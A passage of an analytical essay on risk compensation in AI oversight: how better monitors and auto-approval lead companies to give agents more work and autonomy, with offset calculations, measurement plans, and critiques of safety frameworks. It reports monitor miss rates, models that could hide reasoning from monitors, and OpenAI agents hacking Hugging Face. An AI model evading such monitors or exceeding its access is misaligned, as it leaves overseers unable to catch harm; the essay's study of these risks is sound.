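Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Supervision therefore fell less than the rise in automatic approval suggests.

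The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so an average user would have shown almost no change. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

None of this is direct evidence of risk compensation, because the study didn't measure what happened when an oversight tool improved. People who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start may also have been more likely to keep using Claude Code for 750 sessions. But Anthropic concluded that its agents could already handle more independence than people gave them. If so, a better oversight tool could lead people to give the agents more.

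### How the companies supervise their own agents

AI companies are also giving more freedom to the agents they use themselves. By the end of April, automatic review covered most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by how much text the model processed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers often ran several agent sessions at once and gave agents increasingly complex tasks, while people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August the research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

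Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic once set 16 agents to write a compiler without active human intervention. By November, the company was running 1,000 agents together on a mathematical proof (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). An earlier version of the proof project used dozens of agents directed by a researcher. The 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them.

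Each of the 1,000 agents worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor later reviewed every action. The agents had more freedom to organise their work but could affect very little outside their sandboxes. A measure that counted only the number of agents, or the hours they ran without a person, would make this experiment look far more dangerous than it was.

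Ordinary internal use is harder to contain because agents change code and systems that the company relies on. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They questioned whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code changes, and whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay was fast enough. The documents also named someone who could expand a deployment before an audit was complete, but nobody who could cut it back. If companies work this way in practice, they will find it easier to expand agents' freedom than to reduce it.

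At Anthropic, people read only about thirty summaries of monitored agent activity a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. If agents did four times as much work and people still read thirty summaries, the share of work they covered would fall by three quarters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring before a person responds. This makes better use of limited human time, but oversight then depends more on the automated layers.

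### How extra work uses up the gain

Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 actions a week, of which 1% are harmful. Review catches half of the ten harmful actions, so five get through. The team then adopts a tool that catches 90%. The table shows what happens if the team also gives its agents more work.

| Review | Actions a week | Harmful actions | Get through | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | – |
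| New | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| New | 4,000 | 40 | 4 | 75% |
| New | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 100% |
| New | 6,000 | 60 | 6 | 125% |

At 4,000 actions, the risk per action has fallen by 80%, from 0.5% to 0.1%, but total harm has fallen by only 20%. Without the extra actions, the tool would have prevented four harmful actions a week. The team now prevents only one, so it has lost three-quarters of the benefit. A manager who sees only the risk per action will think the tool has worked almost perfectly, even at 6,000 actions, when total harm is higher than it was before the tool.

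The table's figures hold only if the extra actions are no more dangerous than the old ones. If the team uses the tool to justify giving agents access to customer records, a harmful action among the extra 3,000 might do twice as much damage. Total harm at 4,000 actions would then equal that of seven of the old harmful actions, for an offset of 150%. The figures also depend on the tool working equally well at any volume. If it relies partly on people who have no more time than before, and its catch rate falls to 80%, eight harmful actions will get through instead of four.

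Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough version of this calculation for auto mode. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Users at business customers that had adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

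For every 1,000 dangerous commands, the testers would let about 864 through and auto mode about 110. If 25% more pull requests mean 25% more dangerous commands, auto mode would let through about 138, which would offset only about 4% of its benefit. People may respond more strongly than this average suggests. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. Going from one session to four would let about 440 through and offset about 44% of the benefit. The agent's workload would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the whole benefit.

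This estimate is favourable to auto mode because the testers were poor reviewers. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems may do better. Suppose a careful engineer catches 80% of dangerous actions and the classifier catches 83%, as it did in the launch test. The number that get through falls from 20 to 17 out of every 100. If the engineer then gives the agent 25% more work, the number rises to about 21, so the offset is about 140%. The same tool and extra work can therefore reduce harm for one user and increase it for another.

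Keeping the human reviewer as well as the classifier would have helped very little in the experiment, because auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands and people blocked only six of those. It could help a great deal with the careful engineer as reviewer, if the engineer notices problems that the classifier misses.

### Other reasons for giving agents more freedom

Users may have learned that an agent is reliable. In that case the agent was just as safe before, and people were more cautious than necessary. The rise in interruptions among experienced users fits this explanation, since it suggests they still pay attention. It also fits that the engineer with several sessions goes back to manual review for work that affects other teams.

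Habit is a less comfortable explanation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although the commands were no safer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that reviewers lose skill when an AI system does the work they used to practise on. A reviewer could then spend as long on each decision as before and still catch less. The article is an opinion piece, and its evidence comes mainly from other kinds of work, such as flying. A company can still check for the problem by testing its reviewers with planted errors every few months.

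Agents are also getting better. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' agents were succeeding more often, even as their tasks became more complex. People will hand over longer tasks when agents can finish them. But better agents can't fully explain the longer turns in Claude Code, because turn length grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model.

If risk compensation is the cause, the extra freedom should instead begin when people learn that they have a better tool, and it should be greatest for the tasks that the tool makes safer. Even then, convenience may explain some of it. Auto mode saves people from answering requests, so they might run more agents even if they thought it made no difference to safety. A company could separate the two causes by giving several teams the same tool but at first telling only some of them how well it performed in tests.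 If the informed teams give their agents more freedom than the others do, their belief about safety is probably the reason.

These explanations can all be true at once, and some of the extra freedom may be worth having. Someone judging whether the tool reduced harm needs to know the total harm more than why users gave agents more freedom. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because users who have stopped paying attention need a different remedy from users who have knowingly accepted more risk.

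### A measurement plan

The simplest reliable test is to give the tool to some teams before others. A company with 20 teams could randomly choose ten to get the tool now and give it to the rest in six months. Both groups should get new models on the same day, so that the effect of better models isn't mistaken for the effect of the tool. Comparing each team only with its own past would be misleading. For example, Claude Code users were already adding standing permissions every month, and a tool introduced during that period would have appeared to cause the increase.

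The company should start keeping records several weeks before the first teams get the tool. These should cover how many actions the agents take, what they have permission to do, who or what approves each request, how much damage each task could do, and how long people spend reviewing. Anthropic graded harm from 0, for a reversible change to a user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. With a similar scale, the company could tell whether a team had moved its agents to more dangerous work.

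Recorded incidents are a poor measure of harm because the tool changes how many incidents people detect. In the example, the old review caught five harmful actions a week and missed five. The new tool, at 4,000 actions, catches 36 and misses four. A company that counted only the harmful actions it caught would see a sevenfold rise, even though the number it missed had fallen by a fifth.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a related weakness. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But comparing harm across all sessions also requires knowing what share of each kind the systems flagged. If they flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, they would have flagged about six harmful sessions per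 1,000 in manual mode and seven per 1,000 in auto mode.

To avoid this, auditors should check a random sample of all actions, including those nobody flagged. They shouldn't know which teams have the tool, and they should judge what the agent did before reading its explanation, since Help Net Security notes that reviewers tend to accept the agent's account. Very few actions can do serious damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions through its public API, which lets customers build software on Claude, were irreversible. Auditors can check a larger share of irreversible actions and adjust the totals to account for this.

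The auditors should also be independent of the team that built the tool. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with this kind of access could also audit a random sample of agent actions.

A small difference in total harm takes a lot of data to detect. Even if auditors checked every action, one team would need about 70 weeks under each kind of review to have an 80% chance of distinguishing five harmful actions a week from four. With ten teams in each group, it would take about seven weeks, or longer if the teams differ greatly. A smaller company could still learn something if it measures the volume of work exactly from its logs, estimates the tool's catch rate with planted errors, and checks whether the new tasks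 are more dangerous.

Seven weeks may also be too soon to see the full response, because people's habits in the February study changed over hundreds of sessions. If the teams that got the tool first are still giving their agents more work when the six months end, the company should delay the tool for the remaining teams where it can do so safely. Once every team has the tool, the company will have no comparison group, and any later growth in the agents' freedom will again have several possible explanations.

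## Set up decisions so that the safety gain is kept

A company that finds a large offset can try to reduce it by changing how it makes deployment decisions. It can limit the risk it takes, give someone the power to refuse a release, wait for evidence that a tool works, and loosen its controls in small steps. Governments can also set rules or make developers pay for the harm they cause. Each of these measures blocks only part of the response to a better tool.

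### Limits fixed in advance

A limit on total risk can stop a better tool from making deployment more dangerous. Suppose a company's AI systems carry a 4% chance of serious harm each year, and a new monitor would cut this to 1%. If the limit is 4%, the company can't end up with more risk than it had before the monitor. But it can still add new uses until the risk is back at 4%, which would cancel the whole safety gain.

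To keep some of the gain, the company has to lower the limit when the tool arrives. At a limit of 2%, it can use up at most one of the three percentage points it gained, an offset of 33%. At a limit of 1%, it can't use up any. In general,

maximum offset = (limit − risk with the tool) / (risk without the tool − risk with the tool)

where both risks assume that the company uses its AI systems as before. If the company starts with a risk of 4% but a limit of 6%, the formula gives a maximum offset of 167%. The limit should therefore start close to the risk the company already takes.

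A limit that falls with every improvement gives the company less reason to look for improvements. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers who beat their production targets tended to get higher targets the next year, so many took care not to beat them by much. A company could weaken this effect by deciding in advance to keep, say, three-quarters of any proven gain as safety. In the example, the limit would fall from 4% to 1.75%, and the company could put the remaining 0.75 points toward new uses.

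The limit has to cover everything the company does, because a limit on the risk per task would still allow any number of tasks. The company's risk estimates also have to be accurate. If it thinks its systems are twice as safe as they are, it will stop expanding when it estimates the risk at 1.75%, but the true risk will be 3.5%.

### How aviation used better altimeters

Altimeters that rely on air pressure become less accurate at high altitude, so planes above 29,000 feet once had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. As altimeters and autopilots improved, regulators halved this distance for planes between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. They made the change over part of the North Atlantic in 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. The change created six more flight levels, so more planes could fly at the heights where they burn the least fuel.

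Aviation authorities deliberately traded some of the safety gain for capacity, but under a target set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The target allowed at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from planes losing their vertical separation, with at most half of these caused by technical errors in keeping height. To be approved to fly in this airspace, each plane needed two independent altimeters, an altitude alarm and an autopilot that could hold its height. Monitoring agencies then measured how accurately planes kept their assigned heights.

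This system limited the risk per flight hour, but it didn't keep the extra safety that better altimeters would have provided if planes had stayed as far apart as before. It also didn't limit the total number of accidents. The target allows an average of one fatal accident every 20 years if planes spend 10 million hours a year in the airspace, and one every ten years if they spend 20 million. AI agents' workloads can grow much faster than air traffic, so a developer needs a limit on total risk as well.

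The target also covered human error, which better altimeters can't prevent. In 2006 two planes flying towards each other at 37,000 feet collided over Brazil, and 154 people died. The altimeters were working, but controllers had left both planes at the same height, and one plane's transponder, which would have helped to warn the other, wasn't transmitting. An AI developer that limits only the errors its new monitor is meant to catch could similarly overlook other causes of accidents.

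Regulators could estimate the risk of a collision from measurements of thousands of flights, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Until someone does, a developer can limit things it can count, such as how many irreversible actions its agents take each week and how many people can use a model without its usual safeguards.

Even a precise limit does not restrain people who can raise it whenever they reach it. Lehman Brothers raised its overall risk limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007 and to $4 billion for 2008, the year it collapsed, according to the 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner in its bankruptcy.

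### What the AI companies' frameworks fix

AI companies set their limits in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's firmest promise is to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, the level it introduced with Claude Opus 4, whatever its rivals do. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it departs from the protections described in a report, it has to disclose noteworthy changes and try to ensure that lasting ones don't significantly increase risk. This makes it harder for the company to quietly drop an old protection when a new one arrives.

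Anthropic publishes its goals for stronger protections in a roadmap and grades its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the whole policy, which the board approves after consulting the company's trustees.

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development. But *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.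 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google can still release such a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. When judging misuse risk, Google considers its release likely to add little risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections. Google also acknowledges that its assessments are partly subjective.

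All three frameworks let a company release a dangerous model once its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, but none requires the company to accept less risk as safeguards improve. They therefore work at best like the aviation target, and a better classifier lets the company release a more capable model at the same level of risk.

They are also much less precise than the aviation target, because none gives a number for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk, and that practice at AI companies often departs from established methods. If a company decides what is acceptable only after seeing how good its new tool is, the tool can influence the standard as well as the result.

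### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

The companies have revised these rules often, and the revisions have gone in both directions:

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Rivals may change the overall level of risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats in question don't call for it |
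| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, and adds risk reports and a roadmap | One company can't keep total risk low by itself |
| April 2026 | Google starts tracking some risks at lower levels of capability | Significant risks can appear before the critical level |
| August 2026 | OpenAI extends its monitoring and isolates more of its research systems | Its agents hacked Hugging Face, and Astra might have critical hacking abilities |

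Anthropic's change in February 2026 was the most controversial. In the previous version of its policy, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

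Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the update. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any protections already in place.

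Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither commitment applies to a close race against rivals with weak protections, when companies are under the most pressure to offset a safety gain by taking more risk.

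The company can also pause voluntarily, as Eadicicco reported it did in November 2026. A pause protects the public while it lasts, but the company alone decides when safety has caught up.

In August, OpenAI went further than its written framework required. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models. The company also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It then announced it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

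Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether revisions come from learning or from the normalization of deviance. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if its standards are drifting. By this test, OpenAI's changes in August 2026 look like learning, while Anthropic's in February and OpenAI's in April 2025 were responses to competition. But the table gives the companies' own reasons, so a researcher would have to compare the dates of revisions with those of rivals' releases and safety incidents over several years.

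### Someone with the power to refuse

An independent risk officer can stop executives from using a safety gain to take more risk when a limit is vague or they want to raise it. The best-known evidence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was one of its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

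Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

This doesn't prove that the risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the bank would have been safer even without the officer. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that a fall in risk led to the higher score, but it can't remove the effect of a lasting culture of caution. Such cultures may well exist. In a 2012 study, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended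 to do badly again in 2007 and 2008.

The officer's independence may matter more than the job title. Another 2012 study, by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of to the chief executive. Like the earlier finding, this one may not be causal, but it fits the history of NASA, where safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch.

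Barkett and colleagues recommend that an AI company's safety staff report to people who aren't responsible for meeting release dates. The safety staff should be able to delay or halt a deployment without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. Anyone who objects to a release on safety grounds should get a written answer, and the objection should go to someone outside the chain of command. Before each deployment, staff should imagine that it has failed and describe the decisions that led to the failure. This can reveal how much risk the company has been accepting without discussing it.

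At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision to go ahead, and the board and trustees normally learn of it only afterwards. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two decision-makers disagree. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, which is a useful check but weaker than a veto.

OpenAI has applied a stricter rule to training and testing. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue, whereas at NASA before the *Challenger* disaster, people who wanted to wait had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

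A risk officer's power to refuse can still fail because executives choose who holds the job. Lehman Brothers, for example, replaced its respected chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, in 2007. A risk officer may also overrate a new tool for the same reasons as everyone else. Independence protects against pressure, but an officer who relies on the tool maker's own tests will approve the same mistakes as the executives.

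### Credit only for proven performance

A company can guard against overrating an oversight tool by giving its agents only as much extra freedom as the tool's proven performance justifies. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions in its small launch test, but the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 30%. Suppose a company's old review missed 50%. Using the 17% figure, the company would calculate that its agents could do 2.9 times as much equally dangerous work with no increase in harm, but using the 30% figure, it would allow only 1.7 times as much.

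If the company tested ten times as many actions and found the same miss rate, the plausible maximum would fall to about 21%, and the company could allow 2.4 times as much work. Under this rule, a company that wants to give its agents more freedom has to run better tests. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, it would need about 300 attempts without a miss.

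The tests should come from people who don't profit from the release. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, aren't funded by the developer, and can publish what they find. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the airlines and their regulator.

AI companies have moved partway towards this. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication for the outside assessors it admitted in November. Amodei has proposed that the law require evaluators with employee-like access. But Anthropic's own policy requires a full outside review only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public report. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and the board may decide before they finish.

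Companies also choose their own tests. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. Setting the comparison in advance made it harder to redefine success later, but Anthropic still judged the result itself.

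Until a new tool has a track record, the company should keep its existing protections. Suppose an old monitor misses 30% of harmful actions, and the company believes a new one misses 10% when it really misses 25%. If the company replaces the old monitor, the number of missed actions falls by only a sixth. If it keeps both and they fail independently, only 7.5% of harmful actions get through. In practice the two monitors will often miss the same actions, so the benefit will be smaller. Running both also shows where each one fails.

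The main obstacle to keeping the safety gain is the cost of monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, so a company with two such systems will want to switch one off. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to remove the old protection before the new one is ready. For example, Anthropic let some customers use Fable 5.2 without data retention before it had finished the monitoring system for those customers' own infrastructure.

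A tool's track record also becomes less reliable as models change. A monitor that has worked for a year with one model may not work with a stronger model that hides its reasoning. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend new evidence of safety for every generation of models, however well the previous ones behaved.

### Loosening in steps that can be reversed

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before they receive it. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

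Loosening limits gradually keeps a company from using up the whole expected safety gain before it knows whether the gain is real. Suppose a company expects one harmful action in 10,000 from its agents under a new monitor, but the true rate is one in 1,000. If it immediately increases the agents' workload from 1,000 actions a week to 16,000, there will be about 64 harmful actions in four weeks. If it first doubles the workload to 2,000, there will be about eight. That is still ten times as many as the company expected at that workload, so careful auditors should notice the problem before the next increase.

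The Utah pilot also limits the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a good record can't lead straight to more dangerous prescriptions. While physicians approve every prescription, the company can count how often they change one, which directly measures the AI's errors. Physicians may start to approve prescriptions automatically, as Claude Code's testers did with commands, so the company should sometimes include a deliberate mistake.

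If the AI made no serious errors in the first 100 patients, its true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill. The number of cases in each stage should therefore depend on how much harm an error can do, and the next stage should begin only if the error rate in the last one was low enough.

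Reversing a step is often harder than taking it, because customers build their work around the new freedom and the company may have moved its reviewers to other jobs. Carlucci and colleagues found a named person who could expand a deployment early but nobody who could cut it back. Barkett and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a rollback, and giving the power to halt to someone other than the person who decides to ship. The company could also let each new permission expire after three months unless someone presents fresh evidence for it, so that a forgotten permission ends instead of continuing by default.

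Small steps don't help with decisions that nobody can undo. A company that publishes its model's weights, for example, can't recall every copy. Small steps also don't reveal a very rare catastrophe, because every stage will probably look safe until the catastrophe happens. For such risks, the company has to rely more on fixed limits and on tests in which a failure does no real harm.

### Outside rules and liability

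So far the company has mostly been restraining itself, but it may have little reason to do so if other people suffer most of the harm. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, the developer gains 10 from deploying and loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, while society loses 1,000. The developer therefore deploys at any risk below 10%, but deployment is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 1%.

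Liability narrows this gap. If courts made the developer pay for half of the other 900, it would lose 550 in a catastrophe and would deploy only if the risk were below about 1.8%. If it had to pay for everything, it would deploy only below 1%, as society would want. In either case, a tool that cut the risk from 12% to 4% would no longer lead to a harmful deployment, and the court wouldn't need to know about the tool in advance.

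But a company can't pay more than it has, so if the developer is worth 300, it will deploy at any risk below 3.3%, whatever damages a court would award. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to check whether a monitor works and to charge more when the company expands. For a catastrophe that no insurer could cover, the government has to act beforehand. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a deployment if it poses more risk than society will accept. They also recommend strong security for model weights, so that a reckless group can't steal a system that its developer has decided not to release.

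A legal limit on speed would block a different part of the response. Amodei's proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. Such limits would apply however good a company's monitors were, so a better monitor alone couldn't justify going faster. But the limits could also delay a system that the monitor had made safe, unless lawmakers or regulators kept them up to date.

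Existing laws do less than this. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the companies write the frameworks themselves. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it, so the more detailed promises in its main policy aren't legally binding. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for its legal obligations, and its main framework includes practices that go beyond them. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about 0.00014% of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

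Gallagher argues that outside audits won't solve this if auditors can only check whether a company followed its own lax rules. In US financial auditing, an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. AI could have a similar arrangement, though Gallagher acknowledges the objection that the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good technical standards. An independent expert body could revise its standards faster than a legislature, but it would need enough access to the companies to know what good practice is.

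### When a weak rule makes things worse

A badly placed rule can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that develop a product in turn. A general developer builds an AI model to a certain level of safety and capability. A specialist, such as a company that sells software to hospitals, then improves it and brings it to market. The two share the revenue, and a regulator can require either or both to meet a minimum safety level.

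Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units, so the product has a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns about 0.19 from its safety work after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it had without the rule. The general developer now adds nothing and leaves the specialist to do all the work. The specialist adds only the 0.4 that the law requires. The general developer's profit from safety rises to 0.20, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

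If the regulator instead requires the general developer to reach 0.3 and the specialist to bring the total to 0.6, each company adds 0.3. The product is safer than it was without regulation, and each company earns 0.21. Both do better because each can invest in safety knowing that the other must invest too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule can backfire in this way for a broad range of quadratic costs, if the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The rule backfires only when the safety level it requires is no higher than the level the market would have reached anyway, and never when the regulator targets only the general developer. The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation, so it can't be used to predict the size of the effect in practice.

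Safety falls in this model because of crowding out, which means that one company does less when the law makes another do more. Crowding out can similarly reduce the benefit of an oversight tool. If a law requires hospitals to monitor the AI systems they buy, and a new tool makes this cheap, the developers may spend less on making their models safe. A regulator can reduce this danger by also setting requirements for the developer, and by setting both companies' requirements above what they already do.

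## Choose which oversight research to fund and publish

Researchers and funders rarely get a say in whether a company deploys a model, but they do choose which oversight tools to develop and what to publish about them. If they fear that a company will use a better tool to justify a riskier deployment, they may wonder whether to develop it. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, mostly over RLHF.

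### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in 2023. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI on. He wanted to show that RLHF was practical, so that researchers could move on to harder problems and to more ambitious methods that build on it, such as debate.

The defence appeared soon after the launch of ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Critics thought RLHF had made this success possible by removing a commercial obstacle. Earlier chatbots tended to say things that embarrassed their makers, and RLHF gave OpenAI a flexible way to prevent this. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

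Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. He thought OpenAI could have caused much the same excitement with a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations, because it would have been easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how far models had improved. He also thought others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this last argument, saying that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, so a profitable idea can go unused for some time.

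Microsoft apparently trained its Sydney chatbot without RLHF, and one critic took Sydney's bad behaviour as a sign that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But Sydney also repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

In the exchange below the post, Christiano and this critic tried to quantify the harm. The critic thought ChatGPT had raised AI investment by about $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of a year's total. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

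Both estimates are rough guesses about the release of ChatGPT rather than RLHF. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a similar chatbot without RLHF would have had a similar effect, so RLHF's share would be close to zero.

### Faster progress and riskier decisions

Even if progress sped up by as many weeks as the critic claims, that isn't risk compensation. Trammell suggests that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models, but nobody in the exchange tried to measure this.

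The closest thing to evidence that better oversight tools encourage riskier deployment is that they can remove a commercial obstacle to release. A company that withholds a chatbot because it might insult customers is worried about harm, though mainly to its own reputation. Once RLHF removes that worry, the company may release a model that is polite but also more useful to hackers.

David Krueger describes a similar problem, which he calls the "ditch of danger", in a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and developers are strongly tempted to deploy it. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its developer $1 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The expected loss is about 8,000 lives,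 but the developer personally runs only a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

A funder can weigh faster progress against safety by measuring both as changes in the chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower that chance by two percentage points. Losing four weeks would then raise it by about 0.15 points, and losing sixteen weeks by about 0.6. A tool that brought AGI forward by four weeks would be worth having if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.15 points in other ways.

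The value of a week also changes over time. Christiano thought that losing a week had mattered little in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, losing a week matters more once many people are working on it. He also expected most of any delay to disappear later, because people who had underestimated AI would invest faster when they realised their mistake.

### Problems that leaders can see

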